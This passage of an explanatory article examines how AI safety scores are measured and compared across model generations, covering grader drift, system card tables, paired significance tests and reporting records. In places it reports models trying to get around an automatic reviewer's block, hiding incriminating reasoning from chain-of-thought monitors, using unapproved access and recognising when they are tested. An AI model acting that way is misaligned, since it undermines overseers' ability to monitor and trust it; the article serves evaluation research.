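Li also applied the z-test, a common statistical check, to the same anchor scores after every new observation. The z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting method. Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 27 independent tests at that level would produce at least one about 75% of the time.

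Having too few anchors can be worse than having none, because the team may get an explicit but wrong verdict. One test artificially lowered the grader's scores and used 50 anchors, one anchor score for every 20 answers and a guard window of 50. The monitor wrongly attributed 48 of 60 grader changes to the system. All these tests concern average quality ratings. A harm rate of 1% or 2% gives far fewer informative outputs, so a monitor would probably need much longer to detect a change in it.

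### Old, leaked and chained anchors

The human labels on anchors can go out of date. If people come to regard a kind of response as harmful and a new grader reflects that change, the gap between its grades and the old labels grows. The monitor then correctly flags that the grader has changed, but the new grader may be better. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. One way to replace anchors, suggested by NAEP's rule for new questions, is to use old and new ones side by side for two rounds before retiring the old ones.

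Published anchors can also leak into the training data of a new grader, which may then reproduce the human labels from memory and look more accurate than it is. Zhang and Yang found some signs that familiarity matters. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the research proposals in their test, while Qwen 3.5 recognised 12%, and the gap between the two versions was 0.16 standard deviations larger on recognised proposals. These proposals were also older and better rated, so familiarity may not be the cause. Asking a grader whether it knows an item isn't a reliable check, since Gemma 3 answered that it recognised 36% of the proposals but couldn't support this. A team can keep some anchors private and check whether a new grader does noticeably better on the public ones.

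Errors add up when a team links each grader version only to the one before it. If every link has an independent error with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, as in Sunkavalli's essay example, the standard deviation after nine links is 6.6 × √9, or about 20 points. The final error could then reach 39 points in either direction. An error in the same direction at every link grows faster, so a bias of half a percentage point in a harm rate becomes 4.5 points after nine links. Linking every version directly to the same human-labelled anchors keeps the error at the size of a single link, and re-scoring all the old outputs with the current grader removes the need for links.

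None of these precautions helps when a frozen grader is less accurate on a new model's outputs. If the anchors come from an older model, the grader scores them as accurately as before, and the monitor correctly reports that the grader hasn't changed. If the grader wrongly flags more of the new model's harmless answers, the measured harm rate rises, and the monitor attributes the rise to the system. Re-scoring has the same weakness, because using one grader for both models doesn't make it equally accurate on both.

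A team can detect this only with human labels on the new model's outputs. It can label a fresh sample from each new model and compare the grader's error rates on it with those on the older anchors. If the team then adds these outputs to the anchor set, it has to recalculate the baseline gap. Otherwise, the harder items will look like a change in the grader.

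## How developers and benchmark maintainers report safety trends

Developers often release a model with a *system card*, a document that describes the model's safety tests and safeguards. In its 2026 cards, OpenAI usually prints scores for several earlier models next to those of the new one. Readers who take the old scores from older cards instead can badly misjudge the trend, because the same model's score can differ between cards. On conversations involving hate, for example, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.827 in OpenAI's May card and 1.000 in its August card. Other developers may report trends differently.

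### What "not_unsafe" measures

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the card for an August update of the models behind ChatGPT. Its main safety table covers eight categories of content, such as self-harm and gore, and uses a metric called "not_unsafe", the share of test conversations in which the model produced nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows. The metric doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score of 1.000.

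OpenAI based the conversations on difficult examples from real use and chose cases its existing models didn't handle well. It also tested the models without the additional safeguards that protect ChatGPT's users. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean 10% of ChatGPT's answers are unsafe.

The table lists two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and four earlier ones, GPT-5.3 Instant and three successive versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. Many of the earlier models' scores differ from those in the May card, so OpenAI can't have copied them all from there. It doesn't say whether it had the models answer the prompts again or re-scored stored answers.

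OpenAI also does not name the grader in this part of the card, or give its version, instructions or error rates. OpenAI wrote in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that language models grade the answers for this metric. OpenAI discloses more about some other tests. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the May card, names GPT-4o as the grader for a test of gender stereotypes and reports that GPT-4o's ratings were consistent with human ones.

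OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, calls the metric "safe completion rate" and covers a model's actions as well as its responses. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

### One model with two scores

In both the August and September cards, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because policies, graders, datasets and other details change. Two models appear in both the May and August tables, so comparing their scores can show how much these changes matter.

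| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant, May → August | GPT-5.5 Instant, May → August | Gap between them, May → August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.925 → 0.901 | 0.934 → 0.913 | +0.009 → +0.012 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.927 → 0.934 | 0.957 → 0.957 | +0.030 → +0.023 |
| Extremism | 1.000 → 0.943 | 0.943 → 0.925 | −0.057 → −0.018 |
| Hate | 0.904 → 1.000 | 0.827 → 1.000 | −0.077 → 0 |
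| Self-harm | 0.884 → 0.846 | 0.878 → 0.844 | −0.006 → −0.002 |
| Gore | 0.867 → 0.812 | 0.703 → 0.604 | −0.164 → −0.208 |
| Sexual content | 0.857 → 0.888 | 0.806 → 0.836 | −0.051 → −0.052 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 → 0.872 | 0.810 → 0.829 | −0.035 → −0.043 |

If we compare GPT-5.5 Instant's hate score in the May card (0.827) with GPT-5.6 Sol's in the August card (0.982), unsafe answers seem to have fallen from 17% to 2%. But in the August table alone, the score fell from 1.000 to 0.982. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations, but the hate scores are consistent with a set of 57, in which 0.982 would mean one unsafe answer. The August table therefore provides no evidence that the newer model is better or worse in this category.

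OpenAI gives no specific cause for the shift in the hate scores. It notes that scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models, so changes in the models could explain some of the differences between the cards.

The gap between the two models changed less than their scores did. From one card to the other, scores moved by about 0.045 on average and the gap by about 0.023. In five of the eight categories the gap changed by less than 0.01, so whatever changed there affected both models almost equally. The gap never reversed, although it disappeared in the hate category. Two models provide limited evidence, but the result supports OpenAI's advice to compare models within a table.

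### When a comparison within one table can mislead

The choice of baseline can reverse a trend even within one table. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.765 on gore, an improvement on the original GPT-5.5 Instant (0.604) but a decline from that model's June update (0.827). OpenAI uses the June update as its baseline because ChatGPT's users had that model before, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol differs significantly from it in only two categories, gore and sexual content. Someone who used the original version as the baseline could report progress in both.

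A test can also put older models at a disadvantage. For one jailbreak test in the September card, OpenAI used prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. On high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3%. OpenAI notes that the older models are expected to score low on such prompts. Suppose two models each fail against a fifth of all attacks, independently of each other. If a test contains only attacks that defeated the older model, that model scores 0% and the newer one scores 80%, although they are equally robust.

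A separate attacker, which OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, wrote half of the prompts. This guards against a model that has only learned to resist familiar attacks, but not against the selection effect. A second test in the card is fairer to older models because its attackers adapt to each model's answers over several turns. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too.

The way the evaluator scores answers can affect results as much as the prompts do. HealthBench, the medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, can give longer answers higher scores because they have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length, subtracting 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding the same amount for every 500 below. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 before the adjustment (55.6 against 58.4) but slightly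 higher after it (57.0 against 56.5), because its answers were about a quarter shorter.

This correction is reasonable, but it depends on data from earlier models. OpenAI estimated it by running several models at different levels of verbosity, and the later GPT-6 Sol gives shorter answers than any in that range. Its answers average 977 characters, so the correction adds about 6 points to its score. This makes the adjusted score less certain, and OpenAI acknowledges the problem.

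A model's name may not identify which version was tested, either. On HealthBench Professional, the HealthBench variant for clinicians' questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0 in the August card and 60.5 in the September card. The August score belongs to the version released that month for ChatGPT, while a July version remained in use elsewhere. The September table gives only the name "GPT-5.6 Sol", not the version.

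### The exact paired McNemar test

OpenAI marks changes in the May table as statistically significant according to an exact paired McNemar test. The test is *paired* because both models answer the same prompts. Suppose they answer 100 prompts and the grader labels every answer:

| | New model safe | New model unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model safe** | 80 | 12 |
| **Old model unsafe** | 3 | 5 |

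The old model scores 92% and the new one 83%. The test ignores the 85 prompts on which both models got the same label, because these don't favour either model. If the models were equally safe, each of the other 15 prompts would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 is

p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.035

The numbers in brackets are the number of ways to get 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads in 15 tosses, and the factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. The test is called exact because it uses these counts instead of an approximation. The new model is significantly worse at the usual 5% level.

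The two scores alone don't determine whether the difference is significant. If the split had been 17 to 8, the models would still have scored 92% and 83%, but p would have been about 0.11. Readers therefore need the two counts to check a claim of significance, and OpenAI doesn't print them.

In the May card, GPT-5.5 Instant was significantly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on gore and sexual content. OpenAI calls the models "comparable" in the other six categories, meaning it found no significant difference, but a test with few conversations can miss a large change. In the August card's tests for users under 18, the score on eating disorders rose from 0.635 for the June update to 0.808 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports no significant difference and does not say how many conversations this test used.

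Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss a slow decline. Four successive Instant models in the May table scored 0.924, 0.908, 0.845 and 0.810 on sexual content involving minors. The last drop wasn't statistically significant, but the share of unsafe answers rose from 7.6% for the first model to 19.0% for the fourth. Testing the newest model against the oldest would have shown whether chance could explain that rise. OpenAI's later updates raised the score again.

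### Errors that the test leaves out

The McNemar test accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but it assumes the grader's labels are correct. If the grader makes the same mistake about both models on a prompt, the test ignores that prompt, as it would if the labels were correct. Suppose both models gave harmful answers to 20 of the 80 prompts in the "safe, safe" cell and the grader missed them all. The true scores would be 72% and 63%, but p would still be 0.035.

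Errors that affect only one model are worse for a trend claim. If 9 of the 12 answers counted against the new model were harmless but misclassified because of their style, the true split would be 3 to 3, yet the test would still show a significant decline.

Such an error is plausible in one of the September card's comparisons. OpenAI simulated how its models would behave on internal coding tasks and looked for misaligned behaviour, such as using unapproved access. On the same 50,319 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received 66 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-6 Sol received 42. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because the exact McNemar test gives a p of about 0.03 if no task led to a flag for both models, and a smaller p if any did.

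But the flags came from judging each model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. In a similar comparison, the larger GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, so part of the drop could come from a lower true positive rate. That rate would have to fall by about half to explain the whole drop. OpenAI found this change in Astra's reasoning largely in tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, so the effect on ordinary coding tasks may be much smaller.

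Grader errors matter more when a test includes repeated attacks. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attacks. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, a perfectly safe model would pass only about 60% of tests with 50 attacks. OpenAI notes that the grader must also withstand every attack, and expects results to vary more as the number of attacks grows.

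### Merged, renamed and updated tests

In the May card, OpenAI combined its "hate" and "harassment" tests into one called "hate", because the two overlapped. This can change the "hate" score even if every answer and label stays the same. Suppose a model gave 48 safe answers to 50 hate prompts (96%) and 80 safe answers to 100 harassment prompts (80%). If no prompt appears in both sets, the merged score is 128 out of 150, or 85%, and a chart of "hate" scores would show a drop of 11 points. Removing duplicates can also change the score, since it changes how much each kind of prompt counts.

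The merger can also hide a change. If the newer model gave 43 safe answers to the hate prompts and 85 to the harassment prompts, its merged score would also be 85%, although its hate score had fallen to 86%. Publishing both old scores alongside the merged one for a generation or two would reveal such a change.

OpenAI also renamed "violence" to "gore" in the same card but said the test was unchanged, so readers can continue the series under the new name, subject to the other changes OpenAI warns about.

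When a developer updates a test, it can rerun older models on the new version. In May, OpenAI changed its implementation of HealthBench and recomputed the earlier models' scores. It did the same for several alignment tests in an appendix to the September card. One of these tests measures how often a model tries to get around an automatic reviewer's block on an action. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 5% on the original version and 7.3% on the updated one, while Astra's was zero on both, so the update did not change the conclusion that Astra did better. The change of test could explain the rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, which a reader might otherwise take for a decline in safety.

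The September card also has a dated change log. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the original evaluation incorrectly. Without the log, someone who had copied the first scores might not have known they were no longer valid.

### Reference systems

Readers can compare the May and August cards because GPT-5.3 Instant appears in both. Benchmark maintainers can plan for such comparisons by including a fixed *reference system* in every edition. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades each system by comparing how often its answers violate the benchmark's rules with how often a reference system's answers do.

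However, dividing by a reference system's harm rate doesn't cancel the grader's errors. In an earlier example, a grader with a false positive rate of 5% measured 13.5% for a true harm rate of 10% and 6.7% for a true rate of 2%. If the reference system has the 10% rate and a new system has the 2% rate, the measured ratio is 0.50, although the true ratio is 0.20. The replacement grader, with a false positive rate of 2%, measures 10.8% and 3.8%, a ratio of 0.35. The new system appears to have improved relative to the reference, although neither system has changed.

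The reference system is still useful because its score falls from 13.5% to 10.8%, which shows that something other than the new system changed. The maintainers therefore need to publish the reference system's measured rate, not just the ratio or a grade, and keep using the same version of that system.

### A short reporting record

Readers can judge whether two scores belong in the same series only if each score comes with a record of how the developer produced it. The table lists what this record must include and what the August card provides for its "not_unsafe" scores.

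| Item | What to record | August card, "not_unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model | Version, date and settings | Versions and reasoning level |
| Evaluator | Snapshot name, or a hash of its weights | Not given |
| Grading prompt | Full text or a hash | Not given |
| Decoding | Temperature and other settings of the grader | Not given |
| Parser and threshold | Code version, treatment of unreadable output, cut-off | Not given |
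| Test or reference set | Hash and number of items | General description |
| Error rates | True and false positive rates for each model generation, with the number of human labels | Not given |
| Baselines | Earlier models scored with the same setup | Four earlier versions |
| Paired results | Number of prompts on which only one model was safe | Not given |

A *hash* is a short string computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different string, so matching hashes are strong evidence that two teams used identical files, and the teams don't have to show each other the files. For a hosted grader, the record can contain only the provider's snapshot name.

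Machine translation researchers already use a shorter form of this record. The program sacreBLEU computes BLEU, a score based on the words and phrases that a translation shares with reference translations. With each score it prints a *signature* that lists the number of references, the treatment of capital letters, the method of splitting text into words, the smoothing method and the program's version. A safety score could have a similar line, for example:

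`grader:example-2026-03-01|prompt:4f2a|temp:0|parser:3.1|cutoff:0.5|set:9c1e|n:400`

The signature works well for BLEU because BLEU is a fixed formula, so the settings and the two sets of texts determine the score. The record for a learned evaluator also needs error rates for each generation, and a program can't calculate those without human labels.

Re-scored baselines are probably the most valuable item to readers, and OpenAI already provides earlier models' scores. Error rates are probably the next most valuable, and they require the most work. The remaining items are facts a developer must already have to run the evaluation.

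### Publishing the record without the test

Developers have good reasons to keep test prompts secret. Like published anchors, public prompts can leak into the training data of later models. Publishing jailbreak prompts could also help attackers, and conversations drawn from real use may contain private information.

The September card includes a cybersecurity example of the first problem. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known security flaws. OpenAI believes such scores may be inflated because models could have seen the flaws in training. On an internal version with recently disclosed flaws, GPT-6 Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time. The two versions may differ in difficulty and scoring, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of exposure alone.

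A model can recognise that it is being tested even when the test is secret. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a report on a December 2026 OpenAI post, OpenAI uses fixed tests to compare model generations and detect declines, but acknowledges that these tests cover only known risks and that models can recognise their patterns. In the coding simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 2.56% of cases, GPT-6 Sol's in 4.76% and Astra's in 8.83%. When OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks on which none of the three showed such awareness, GPT-6 Sol still received about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same as the original 36%. This check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't write down.

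OpenAI reported similar results for the GPT-6.2 models and Astra on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi argues that OpenAI is therefore losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the real challenges to become harder. He measures neither effect, but his argument is a good reason not to treat an unchanged score as proof that safety has stayed the same.

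Developers can publish most of the reporting record without revealing their test prompts, including the grader's name, settings and error rates, and the number of prompts. They can also publish a hash of the test set, which lets readers check whether two cards report results on the same set. Publishing a hash of each prompt would show how much two different sets overlap, but the developer would have to add the same secret string to every prompt before hashing to prevent outsiders from testing guesses about short prompts.

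The grading instructions are harder to publish, because people could use them to write harmful answers that the grader passes. A developer that wants to keep them private can publish a hash of them and show the text to an outside auditor. The auditor could also run the hidden prompts and check a sample of the labels. AILuminate hides the prompts of its official test so that developers can't train on them directly. Readers then have to trust the maintainers' account of what changed between editions, which makes the rest of the record more important.
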